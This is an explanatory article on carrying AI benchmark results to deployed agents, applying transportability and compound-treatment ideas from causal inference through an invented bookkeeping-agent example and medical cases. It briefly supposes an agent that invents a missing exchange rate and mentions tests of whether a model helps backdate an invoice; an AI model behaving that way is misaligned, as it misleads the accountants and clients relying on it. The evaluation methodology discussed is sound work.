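# Carrying AI evaluation results to deployed systems: when scaffolds, tools and prompts change the treatment rather than the population

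## What does a test of an AI model measure, and what differs once the model is deployed?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring its answers. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, government institutes run them to look for dangerous abilities, and companies use the scores to decide what to buy. Nearly all of them want to know how a system will behave later, on other tasks and for other users, usually inside software that the evaluator never ran. Researchers who study cause and effect long ago faced the same problem of applying results from one setting to another in drug trials and social programmes. They use the term transportability for the conditions under which one can use a causal result from one setting to compute the corresponding result in another.

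Suppose a developer wants to sell a language model to accountants. An evaluator first runs it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, about bookkeeping and tax. A short program sends the model one question at a time through a programming interface that only carries text in and out. The model can write up to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and cannot look anything up. The program compares each answer with the key and records a 1 or a 0. A few items test the model's conduct by having the user ask for help backdating an invoice, and the program records whether the model complies.

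Some months later a software company builds the same model into a bookkeeping agent and quotes the benchmark score on its sales page. An accountant gives the agent a job, such as reconciling a client's bank statements with the ledger, and leaves it to work. The agent can open and change the client's files. Before each job the software sends the model several thousand words of instructions about house style, confidentiality and when to ask a human. The agent may use two million tokens, where the test allowed 2,000.

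The case is invented but ordinary. People often use benchmark scores to draw conclusions the scores don't support, and Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, attributes this partly to a habit of speech. A developer tests "the model", a deployer uses "the model", and readers infer from the shared label that the two are the same.

### The model and what surrounds it

Here, "model" means only the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns text into a probability for each possible next token. It needs other software to open a file, run a program or remember yesterday's job.

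This software can be as simple as a loop that takes in a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes this loop as the most basic machinery an agent can have. In the bookkeeping agent, the prompt might be "reconcile March". The model first outputs a request to open the March statement. The software opens the file, adds its text to the conversation and calls the model again on the longer text. The model then outputs a request for the ledger, and the loop continues until the model produces a finished report or the budget runs out.

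The scaffold is the software that turns a model into a working system by looping its calls, splitting tasks and passing results between calls. Some writers use "scaffold" only for what a developer assembles before a run, and "harness" for the program that executes it. But *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* observes that the running program keeps rebuilding what the developer assembled, so the two phases overlap. One word can therefore cover both what the developer assembles and the program that runs it.

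Scaffolds differ in which components they include. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five common ones: an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, an interface for calling tools, a working memory that persists between steps, a set format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt for self-criticism after each step. If a developer can switch each one on or off, the same model can run in 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, not counting changes to the wording of the prompts.

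They also differ in how much they leave to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scale. At one end, the software performs every critical step and the model only fills slots in a template. At the other, the model handles everything, including submitting the final records. In between, the software does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry or skip when something fails. So if the bookkeeping agent recovers from a corrupted file, the reason may be a retry rule written by a programmer. For a related reason, *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does not run its tests inside commercial products. A score from such a product reflects its engineering as well as the model, and nobody can reproduce the score after the next update.

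The setup around a model includes several things besides the scaffold. Tool access is the set of outside functions the model can call, such as a file reader, a web browser or a program that runs code. The system prompt is the instructions and background that the model receives before the user's first message. The token budget caps how much the model may read and write on one task. Safeguards are measures, such as filters, that a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from the model. The setup also includes settings that few users see, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is.

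All of this makes up the configuration, meaning everything fixed around the model in a given use. The benchmark run also had a configuration, though a sparse one. The evaluator chose to give the model no tools, a 2,000-token limit and a single question per call.

Official documents do not always distinguish a model from its configurations in the same way. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, counts copies with different tools or safety measures as versions of the same model, and lets "model" refer to whichever versions the context requires. In the stricter vocabulary, those copies are one model in several configurations. The code also counts a copy that someone has trained further for a special purpose as a version, but that training changes the network itself, so it is better to call the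 result a second model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators try to learn about both a system's capabilities and its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Finding a duplicated payment in 400 pages of statements depends on the bookkeeping agent's capability. Its propensities affect whether it mentions the duplicate when nobody asked, or goes along with the backdated invoice. A bad tendency can produce the same wrong answer as a missing skill. For example, an agent that invents a missing exchange rate may be able to look it up. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studies several such tendencies, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge.

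Measuring a capability usually requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to bring out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of ten members that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns that without elicitation a test can miss abilities that a model does not display under default settings. It also warns that elicitation can lead evaluators to overstate a model's ability. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, so the guide recommends tuning on some items (typically 70 to 80 per cent) and reporting results on others.

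How hard an evaluator tries to draw out a model's abilities depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who fears that criminals will misuse a model wants to know what a determined person could get out of it, and may rewrite prompts to reduce refusals or run the model with its safeguards off. Someone choosing bookkeeping software wants to know how it will perform in ordinary use. The scoring rule can also differ. Under a rule called pass@k, an item counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves an item in 30 per cent of independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of passing it under pass@10, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. For an accountant who runs the job once, the relevant figure is 30 per cent.

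This picture fits propensities less well than capabilities. A capability has something like an upper limit that an evaluator can aim for, whereas a propensity is how often a model behaves a certain way in given circumstances. An evaluator who changes those circumstances to get a cleaner measurement may measure a different rate.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

The vocabulary of causal inference comes mostly from medicine and the social sciences. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce it with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies within five days, but would have lived without it, so the transplant affected his survival. Hera receives one and lives, but would have lived anyway, so it had no effect on hers. Each conclusion compares two outcomes for the same person, one with the transplant and one without, which are called potential outcomes.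 In practice only one of the two can be observed, so researchers usually estimate an average effect over a group of people instead.

In the bookkeeping example, the unit is a case, meaning one task from one user in one environment. The treatment is the change whose effect we want to measure, here using one model instead of another. The outcome, *Y*, is the evaluator's score, such as 1 for a correct reconciliation and 0 for a wrong one.

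A potential outcome is defined for a particular treatment, and naming only the model leaves out much of that treatment. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) handles treatments that can take many forms by treating the potential outcome as a function that assigns a number to every treatment a unit might receive. Similarly, let *Y*(*m*, *v*) be the outcome a case would have if model *m* handled it in configuration *v*. Suppose the answer to a tax question depends on a clause in the client's lease. If *v* is the bare interface, the model has to guess and gets it wrong, so *Y*(*m*, *v*) = 0. If *v* is the agent, the same model opens the lease and gets it right, so *Y*(*m*, *v*) = 1.

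This notation connects to data through an assumption called consistency, which is that a case's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment it received. The notation also requires that one case's outcome not depend on how other cases were treated. Hernán and Robins give an example in which Zeus is so upset by Hera's operation that he does not survive his own. A bookkeeping agent that carries notes from one client's job into the next would raise the same problem.

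Unlike doctors, evaluators can observe several potential outcomes for a single case, because they can reset a benchmark item and run it again with another model or scaffold. Language models' results vary from run to run, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that some variation remains even with the temperature at zero. It is therefore convenient to read *Y*(*m*, *v*) as a success rate over repeated trials where necessary. Evaluators cannot observe the outcome in a configuration that they have not run, or on a job that exists only in an accountant's office.

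*W* stands for the features that vary between cases, including those of the task (its length, its language, whether it depends on a document), the user (an experienced accountant or a trainee) and the environment (tidy files or unsorted scanned receipts). It also includes features of the workplace. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that people credit a model with results that may arise from workflow constraints, incentives or the way staff interact with the system. If a senior partner checks every reconciliation before it goes out, the error rate that clients see depends partly on her checks.

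The population is the set of cases that an average covers. A benchmark doesn't fully specify that set. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A published percentage can refer to either, and the two have different margins of error.

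The mix of cases can decide which of two models looks better. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) gives an example from a benchmark on following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88 per cent of the easy questions and 36 per cent of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80 and 45 per cent. Llama leads by 8 points on easy questions and trails by 9 on hard ones, so it scores higher on a test made up of these two kinds only if more than 9/17 of the questions, about 53 per cent, are easy.

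Binette and Reiter's remedy is to state the estimand, the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. They borrow the idea from drug trials, where the guidelines of ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, call an estimand "a precise description of the treatment effect reflecting the clinical question". For AI evaluation, they ask evaluators to specify the population, how they obtain and handle the data, the measure of success, and the method of averaging, and also to say what they are evaluating. For an agent, a complete answer to that last question names both the model *m* and its configuration *v*.

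### Two averages

An asterisk marks the deployment setting, where *v*\* is the configuration, *W*\* denotes the features of the cases, and E\* is an average over those cases. E without an asterisk is an average over the test's cases. The benchmark score estimates E[*Y*(*m*, *v*)], the model's average outcome over the test's cases in the test's configuration. The accountant's decision depends on E\*[*Y*(*m*, *v*\*)], the average outcome over real clients' jobs in the software the firm will run. To choose between its present model *m*₀ and a new one *m*₁, the firm needs E\*[*Y*(*m*₁, *v*\*) − *Y*(*m*₀, *v*\*)], but the benchmark estimates E[*Y*(*m*₁, *v*) − *Y*(*m*₀, *v*)]. The question is when we can work out the deployment quantity from the test quantity, and what further information we need to do so.

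In practice, *v*\* is seldom a single configuration. One firm adds its own instructions to the system prompt, another forbids the agent to change files, and the software company changes the scaffold every month. The deployment average is then taken over a distribution of configurations as well as cases.

A made-up example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose every question is either general or depends on a client's document, and that each kind is equally hard in the benchmark and in the accountants' work. Over the bare interface, the model gets 90 per cent of the general questions and 20 per cent of the document questions right. Inside the agent, it gets 80 per cent of the general questions right, because the long system prompt distracts it a little, and 70 per cent of the document questions, because it can open the files. General questions make up 80 per cent of the benchmark and 30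 per cent of the accountants' work.

| | Test cases | Deployment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bare interface, *v* | 76% | 41% |
| Agent, *v*\* | 78% | 73% |

The evaluator sees only the top left cell, but the accountants' actual use corresponds to the bottom right one. Moving the bare model from the benchmark to the accountants' questions would lower its score by 35 points. Replacing the bare model with the agent would add 2 points on the benchmark and 32 on the accountants' questions, so the benchmark gain gives little indication of the gain in deployment. The benchmark score of 76 is close to the deployed figure of 73 only because the harder questions and the more helpful configuration happen to offset each other. If a firm switched file access off, and the agent then did no better than the bare model on document questions, the deployed figure would fall to 38.

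## When can an effect found in one population be carried to another?

In the bookkeeping example, the bare model's score fell from 76 to 41 per cent only because the mix of questions changed. Anyone who knew the accountants' mix and the model's success rate on each kind of question could have calculated the lower score without a new test: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41. Much of the theory of transportability is about when a calculation like this is legitimate.

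Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce the problem with two cities. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and where they can observe people but cannot run an experiment. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the New York result follows from a transport formula:

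*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = sum over *z* of *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and the asterisk marks the target population, New York. do(*x*) means someone sets the treatment to *x*, as in a trial, instead of leaving people to choose it. The first term after "sum" comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population records. The formula gives the outcomes under one treatment, so to find the effect, a researcher applies it once with the treatment and once without, then subtracts.

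Suppose the treatment prevents 10 illnesses per 100 young people and 2 per 100 old people. If Los Angeles is 70 per cent young, the treatment prevents an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 illnesses per 100 people there. If New York is 40 per cent young, the average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. A researcher who used the Los Angeles average for New York would overstate the benefit by almost half.

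Age is an effect modifier in this example because it is a feature of the cases that is fixed before treatment, and the treatment's effect differs by age. Question difficulty was an effect modifier in Binette and Reiter's comparison of Llama with Mistral. To carry over a difference in risk, researchers need to adjust only for features that both modify that difference and are distributed differently in the two populations.

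Whether a feature modifies an effect depends on how one measures the effect. Suppose that without treatment 20 per cent of the young and 4 per cent of the old fall ill, and that treatment halves both figures. The benefit is again 10 points for the young and 2 for the old, so age modifies the risk difference but not the risk ratio, which is one half in both groups. A researcher could carry the ratio to New York without adjusting for age, but would need New York's untreated risk, 10.4 per cent, to convert it into a risk difference of 5.2 points. But Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transporting* that carrying over an odds ratio may require adjustment even for variables that don't modify it.

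Demographers have used this arithmetic, called standardisation, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim asked what justifies assuming that the age-specific effects are the same in both cities.

### Selection diagrams

They answer with a causal diagram, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the diagram. To compare two populations, a researcher makes a selection diagram by drawing one causal diagram for both and adding a square, called a selection node, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism or background factors might differ between them.

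In the age example, the diagram has one selection node, which points at age. No selection node points at the outcome, which means we assume that New Yorkers and Angelenos of the same age respond alike. Every missing node represents a specific assumption of sameness that a critic can dispute. A researcher unwilling to make any such assumption would have to put a node on every variable, and the Los Angeles trial would then be no help in New York.

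To find out what to adjust for, the researcher first deletes the arrows into the treatment, because only the experimenter determines who gets it in a trial. She then traces the remaining paths from the selection nodes to the outcome. If holding a set of measured, pre-treatment variables fixed blocks all of these paths, that set can serve as *z* in the transport formula. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. In the age example, the only path runs through age, so adjusting for age is enough. If New Yorkers differed only in being more willing to take the drug, the selection node would point only at the treatment. Deleting the arrows into the treatment would remove that path, and the trial result would carry over unchanged.

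The difficult part is deciding where the nodes go, which requires knowing how the two populations came to differ. Pearl and Bareinboim's other two examples show that data on the difference cannot replace this knowledge.

### One observed difference, several formulas

Suppose neither city's data include age, but both record language proficiency, and New Yorkers are more proficient. Proficiency has no effect on the treatment or the illness and is only a proxy for age. One explanation is that the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier. The selection node then points at proficiency, no path leads from it to the outcome, and the Los Angeles effect applies unchanged in New York. Another explanation is that proficiency depends on age in the same way in both cities and New Yorkers are older. The node then points at age, and the effect changes.

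The true benefit in New York depends on why its proficiency rate differs from that of Los Angeles, as some invented figures show. Suppose every old person in both cities is proficient. Los Angeles is 70 per cent young, and 30 per cent of its young people are proficient, so 51 per cent of the city is proficient. In New York the figure is 72 per cent. That could be because New York is only 40 per cent young, with the same 30 per cent of its young people proficient, or because it is also 70 per cent young but 60 per cent of its young people are proficient. The true benefit is 5.2 points in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

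A researcher who put proficiency into the transport formula as if it were age would get 6.6 points, which is wrong in both cases because proficient people in the two cities are different mixtures of young and old, so their average responses differ. More data on proficiency would not help, because both explanations fit the same observations. An evaluator risks the same mistake by reweighting benchmark items by length when difficulty is what changes the models' relative performance.

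In Pearl and Bareinboim's remaining example, the variable that differs lies on the causal path between treatment and outcome. A drug lowers cholesterol, and lower cholesterol reduces heart disease, though the drug also has some direct effect. After the trial, manufacturers start selling other products that lower cholesterol, so the same city some years later is in effect a new population. If the only change is in how cholesterol responds to the drug, the correct formula is

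*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = sum over *z* of *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z* | *x*)

The calculation now weights the treated outcome by how common each cholesterol level is among people who take the drug, and the untreated outcome by how common each level is among people who don't. Suppose that in the trial, 5 per cent of treated patients with low cholesterol and 15 per cent of those with high cholesterol developed heart disease. Among untreated patients, the figures were 6 and 16 per cent.

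| | Original trial | Later population |
|---|---|---|
| Low cholesterol, with the drug | 80% | 90% |
| Low cholesterol, without the drug | 20% | 60% |
| Heart disease, with the drug | 7% | 6% |
| Heart disease, without the drug | 14% | 10% |

The benefit falls from 7 points to 4. If half the later population takes the drug, 75 per cent of that population has low cholesterol. A researcher who used that figure for both treated and untreated people, as one would with age, would find a benefit of only 1 point, because assuming the same cholesterol in both groups removes most of the drug's effect.

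This formula requires that no hidden factor influence both who takes the drug and their cholesterol. If health-conscious people are more likely both to take the drug and to keep their cholesterol low, comparing takers with non-takers gives the wrong weights. The researchers could then run a smaller second trial in the later population to measure only cholesterol.

### When the outcome itself may differ

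All of these repairs assume that the last step, from treatment and covariates to outcome, works the same way in both populations. A selection node on the outcome means that this step may differ, so people who match on every measured feature may still respond differently. A single arrow connects the node to the outcome, with no variable in between to hold fixed.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect from the target population's data alone. If no hidden factor influences both whether people take the treatment and how they fare, researchers can get a valid answer by comparing takers with non-takers in New York, without using the Los Angeles trial.

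If there is such a hidden factor, no method works without further assumptions. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this with a counterexample, which can be put in medical terms. Half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and people who choose for themselves take the drug exactly when they have the trait. In Los Angeles, people recover if they have either the drug or the trait but not both. In New York, everyone who chooses for themselves recovers. This could be because the rule there is reversed, so that people recover when they have both or neither, or because New Yorkers recover whatever they do. If a doctor gave the drug to everyone in New York, half would recover under the first explanation and all would recover under the second. Yet both explanations are consistent with everything anyone could observe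 in New York without assigning the drug, and with every observation and experiment in Los Angeles.

The same article gives an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and either returns a valid transport formula or identifies the part of the diagram that prevents it from finding one. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is complete, so if it finds no formula, none exists for that diagram. This result covers the worst case, in which any variable may modify any effect. Someone who assumes more, for instance that influences add up, can sometimes transport an effect even when the algorithm finds no formula.

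Several studies together may also be enough to carry an effect to another population when no single study is, if each supplies a different part of the formula. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) contrasts this with ordinary meta-analysis, which he describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

### The conditions and how to apply them

Applied researchers usually work from a list of four conditions. The original study must be sound, and both populations must receive the same version of the treatment. The other two conditions concern the population.

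Exchangeability given covariates means that, among cases with the same measured features *W*, the average potential outcome under each treatment is the same in the study as in the target. This is the potential-outcomes counterpart of finding an S-admissible set. A researcher who wants only the difference between two treatments needs a weaker condition, that the average difference at each level of *W* is the same in the study as in the target.

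Positivity means that every combination of relevant features found in the target also occurs in the study. A benchmark with no document questions would have no results to reweight for 70 per cent of the accountants' work. Experts disagree on whether the reverse must also hold. Webster-Clark and colleagues require only that the study cover the target. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, also requires every kind of study participant to have some chance of belonging to the target. For an average over the target population, covering the target looks sufficient, because study participants with no counterpart there can be given a weight of zero.

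*Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to make the adjustment. The researcher pools the two datasets, estimates each person's odds of being in the study rather than the target given their features, and weights each study participant by the inverse of those odds. With 1,000 people from each city, 700 of those from Los Angeles and 400 of those from New York are young, so each young participant gets a weight of 400/700, or about 0.57. Each old participant gets a weight of 600/300, or 2. The weighted trial then contains 400 young and 600 old people, and its average benefit is 5.2 points, as before. With one covariate, this gives the same result as the transport formula. Weighting becomes useful when there are a dozen covariates and many combinations of them occur only once or twice.

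Another method is to use the trial data to fit a model that predicts outcomes from treatment and covariates, apply it to each member of the target population and average the predictions. "Doubly robust" methods combine this with weighting and give a valid estimate if either the weighting model or the outcome model is right.

Webster-Clark and colleagues use weighting and outcome modelling to carry the result of a trial of two chemotherapy regimens given after breast cancer surgery to a target population of 46,739 women in a national registry. The trial enrolled women between 2002 and 2010, while those in the target were diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. Women over 60 made up 25.6 per cent of the trial and 60.1 per cent of the target. In the trial, the risk of dying within six years was 1.3 percentage points higher with paclitaxel than with a combination of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide.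 The estimated difference in the target was 2.4 points with weighting and 2.6 with outcome modelling.

The weighted estimate is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 5.5 points, wider than the trial's own interval of −0.5 to 3.2, and both include zero. The adjustment could also use only what both datasets recorded. The status of HER2, a protein that affects how breast cancer is treated, was unknown for 53 per cent of trial patients, so the researchers had to combine "negative" with "unknown". Weighting by patients' features also would not correct for changes in the rest of cancer care between the trial and the registry. Those changes would call for a selection node on the outcome.

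Researchers who suspect they have missed an effect modifier can at least estimate how much it could matter. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes several methods, including bounds for a modifier that was recorded in the trial but not in the target data. In the two-city example, someone who knew only that 30 to 50 per cent of New Yorkers were young could still conclude that the benefit was between 4.4 and 6 points.

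### How medicine uses these methods

Most published work on carrying effects between populations is still about methods. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that carried a numerical effect from one population to another. Of these, 44 were developing methods and only 20 set out to answer a practical question. The busiest year was 2024, with 20 studies, only one of which set out to answer a practical question.

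The practical studies often left out the reasoning that selection diagrams are meant to make explicit. Twelve of the 20 reported no specific approach to choosing covariates beyond including baseline characteristics, possible effect modifiers or whatever the data contained. Four published a causal diagram, and 14 discussed or tested positivity or the assumption that outcomes arise in the same way in both populations. The proxy example shows that adjusting for the wrong variable can give a wrong answer under every explanation, so a list of covariates without a causal argument is weak support for a transported estimate.

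Transported estimates are hard to check. Testing directly whether outcomes arise in the same way in both populations requires treatment and outcome data from the target, and people usually use these methods because they lack such data. Nine of the 20 studies had complete data, mostly because they aimed to explain why results differed between places. Adamson and colleagues call for systematic comparisons of transported estimates with local studies, to learn when a transported estimate can replace a local study. They also advise against the analysis when important effect modifiers are missing or the two health systems differ too much.

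The agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for have little experience with such estimates. For *Demonstrating transportability of real-world evidence*, Jaksa, Adamson and colleagues (2026) drew on a meeting of 52 participants from these agencies, drug companies, universities and patient groups. They report no agreed threshold for deciding whether the assumptions hold well enough. In one case they describe, researchers carried survival estimates for an aggressive breast cancer from the United States to France, although the French data lacked some socioeconomic factors, because they judged that these probably mattered little. Jaksa and colleagues suggest starting with a simple comparison of patients and care in the two places, and leaving the results unadjusted if the comparison gives no reason to expect different outcomes. *RWE Submission for European Regulators and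 Payers* recommends that companies name the likely effect modifiers and plan their sensitivity analyses in advance, which would make it harder to choose covariates to get a preferred result.

### Differences made by design

In a footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim restrict their 2014 paper to "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". By man-made they mean disparities between two samples that researchers draw from one population by different criteria, a problem usually studied separately as selection bias. Selection bias matters for benchmarks because people choose the items. If the builders of a tax benchmark kept only the document questions that earlier models got wrong, those questions would be harder than the accountants' document questions. Reweighting by question type would then underestimate the success rate on the accountants' questions.

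The theory also assumes that do(*x*) refers to the same action in both settings. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists this among the standard assumptions, which are that the two settings share variables, a causal graph and "intervention semantics". The assumption can hold even if New York's population is older than Los Angeles's, but it fails if doctors in the two cities give different drugs under the same name.

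## What goes wrong when one treatment comes in several versions?

Many treatments vary far more than a drug does. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) call treatments that people can carry out in many different ways "compound treatments". Their example is preventing obesity, which one city might do by getting residents to exercise and another by getting them to eat less. Exercise and diet can each affect the heart in ways that don't depend on weight, so the two cities could prevent obesity equally well in identical populations and still prevent different numbers of heart attacks. Hernán and VanderWeele conclude that the effect of a compound treatment depends on the distribution of its versions in the population. When nobody knows what the versions are, the effect can be unpredictable.

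Hernán and Robins show the same problem in a single person. Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. A researcher therefore has to specify how Zeus gains the weight before the question of what would happen to him has a single answer.

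### Consistency and related assumptions

Consistency ties a person's observed outcome to her potential outcome under the treatment she received. This presupposes that she has only one such potential outcome, so consistency is less obvious than it looks. The presupposition fails for Zeus, who has two potential outcomes under "gain 20 kilograms".

The same two researchers work out the consequences in a second article, *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011). They write a potential outcome with two labels, as in *Y*(*x*, *v*), the outcome a person would have under treatment *x* in version *v*. If *x* is an operation that any of three surgeons might perform, each patient has three potential outcomes under surgery. Treatment-variation irrelevance is the assumption that these are all the same for any given patient:

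*Y*(*x*, *v*) = *Y*(*x*, *v*′) for every person and every pair of versions *v* and *v*′

If this holds, the version label is unnecessary, and consistency means that everyone who received *x* has the outcome *Y*(*x*). If it fails, consistency can still hold for each version separately. A patient of the second surgeon would then have the outcome *Y*(*x*, 2). But a researcher can use this weaker statement only if she knows which surgeon operated on each patient.

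The statistician Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, requires that a treatment have no relevant versions and that one person's outcome not depend on how others are treated. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, describe it as the assumption that each person has only one potential outcome under each condition. They argue that influence between people also creates versions. In their example, researchers assign some people to cycle and others not to, and a man in the group that doesn't cycle notices how happy the cyclists look and takes up running. For him, "no cycling while others cycle" is a different treatment from "no cycling while nobody cycles". If only spouses influence each other in this way, a researcher can deal with it by defining four conditions instead of two, according to whether each spouse cycles.

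### The effect as a weighted average

Schwartz and colleagues use the same cycling trial to explain ordinary versions. Researchers randomly assign people either to ride 30 miles a week on a local path or not to ride, and record who loses at least five pounds. Part of the path is hilly and part is flat, but the researchers don't know this. Some people would lose the weight only on the flat part, where they ride faster, some only on the hills, where they work harder, and some on either.

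Schwartz and colleagues give no percentages, so the figures here are invented. Flat rides cause 10 per cent of people to lose the weight, and hilly rides cause 30 per cent to. Nobody loses it without riding. If 80 per cent of the riders use the flat part, the effect in the trial will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per cent. If only 20 per cent do, the effect in the same people will be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 per cent.

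In general, the average outcome under a compound treatment is the average outcome under each version, weighted by how common that version is among the people treated:

E[*Y*(*x*)] = sum over *v* of E[*Y*(*x*, *v*)] × *P*(*v* | *x*)

This simple form holds when the version people get is unrelated to how they would respond to it, for example, when people are randomly assigned where to ride.

Adjusting for riders' characteristics, such as age, fitness and diet, cannot change the estimate from 14 to 26. The riders are the same people in both cases, so weighting them to resemble the target population gives each rider a weight of 1 and leaves the estimate at 14. A researcher has to reweight by terrain instead. To predict the result with 80 per cent hilly rides from the trial with 20 per cent, she gives each hilly rider a weight of 80/20 = 4 and each flat rider a weight of 20/80 = 0.25. This gives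 the right answer, 26, but it requires a record of which terrain each rider rode on.

The error can occur even when the population stays the same. Schwartz and colleagues imagine researchers who find a large effect in a trial with mostly hilly rides and then set up a programme in which everyone rides on the flat. With the figures above, the effect would fall from 26 to 10 per cent even if the programme enrolled the same people as the trial.

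### Who gets which version

Often the version depends on the person. Sicker patients may get better surgeons, for instance. The formula then needs the measured features *w* of each person, and for a target population, marked again with an asterisk, it becomes

E\*[*Y*(*x*)] = sum over *w* and *v* of E[*Y*(*x*, *v*) | *w*] × *P*\*(*v* | *x*, *w*) × *P*\*(*w*)

The last term is the mix of people in the target, and reweighting people corrects only that term. The middle term is the rule that determines which version people with features *w* get. The formula also assumes that, among people with the same *w*, the version they get is unrelated to how they would respond, and that each version works as well for them in the target as in the study.

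Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of an operation, with identical patients and identical written protocols, that get very different results because of this middle term. The protocols don't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and less experienced surgeons take the rest, and hardly anyone dies. In the other, hospitals ignore both risk and experience when they pair patients with surgeons, and many patients die. Some invented death rates show how large the difference could be:

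| | Experienced surgeon | Less experienced surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 2% | 40% |
| Low-risk patients | 1% | 1% |

If half the patients are at high risk, the death rate with careful matching is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 per cent. If surgeons are assigned at random and each kind does half the operations, it is 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 1 = 11 per cent. The two trials have the same mix of patients and the same overall mix of versions, since experienced surgeons perform half the operations in each, so they differ only in which surgeons operate on which patients.

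A researcher with data only from the carefully matched trial could not have predicted the 11 per cent. In that trial, experienced surgeons lose 2 per cent of their patients and the others lose 1 per cent, so experience looks slightly harmful. Recording each patient's risk would explain this but would not supply the missing figure of 40 per cent, because none of the less experienced surgeons in that trial operated on a high-risk patient. Positivity therefore applies to versions as well as people, meaning that every version a given kind of person might get in the target has to occur in the study among people of that kind.

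A difference between versions of a treatment can also look like a difference between people. In another of Hernán and Robins's invented datasets, heart transplants raise the risk of death by 30 percentage points among Romans and have no average effect among Greeks. Nationality is an effect modifier in the statistical sense, but the reason could be that surgeons in Greece are better. If so, improving surgery in Rome might remove the difference. Hernán and Robins call nationality the surrogate effect modifier and quality of care the causal one. Adjusting for nationality would predict the effect well in a city where Greeks and Romans still get the surgery they got in the study, but it would fail for Greeks who have their operations in Rome.

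VanderWeele and Hernán raise the same possibility for racial disparities in health. Black and white patients with acute respiratory distress might be equally likely to get a recommended form of ventilation, while hospitals monitor the black patients less closely. A researcher needs data on the quality of monitoring to separate its effect from a difference in how patients respond to ventilation. With that data, she can estimate how the black patients would have fared with the same quality of monitoring as similar white patients.

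### What researchers can learn without recording versions

A randomised trial still estimates a causal effect when the treatment has hidden versions. VanderWeele and Hernán show that the usual comparison of the two groups estimates the difference between giving everyone the treatment and giving everyone the alternative, if each person gets whichever version the study's arrangements would have given them. Researchers don't need to know the versions to estimate this.

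Sometimes this average is what people want to know. A patient who is deciding whether to have an operation but cannot choose her surgeon needs the average over the surgeons she might get. A health service comparing surgery with radiation for cancer also needs an average, because its best surgeon cannot perform every operation.

Without randomisation, researchers have to adjust for more than they would if the treatment had only one version. A patient's health plan may influence both whether she has surgery and which surgeon performs it, without affecting her survival in any other way. A researcher who assumed all surgery was the same would see no reason to adjust for the plan. But if generous plans pay for more operations and for better surgeons, patients who have surgery will tend to have better surgeons than the average patient would get, and surgery will look more effective than it is.

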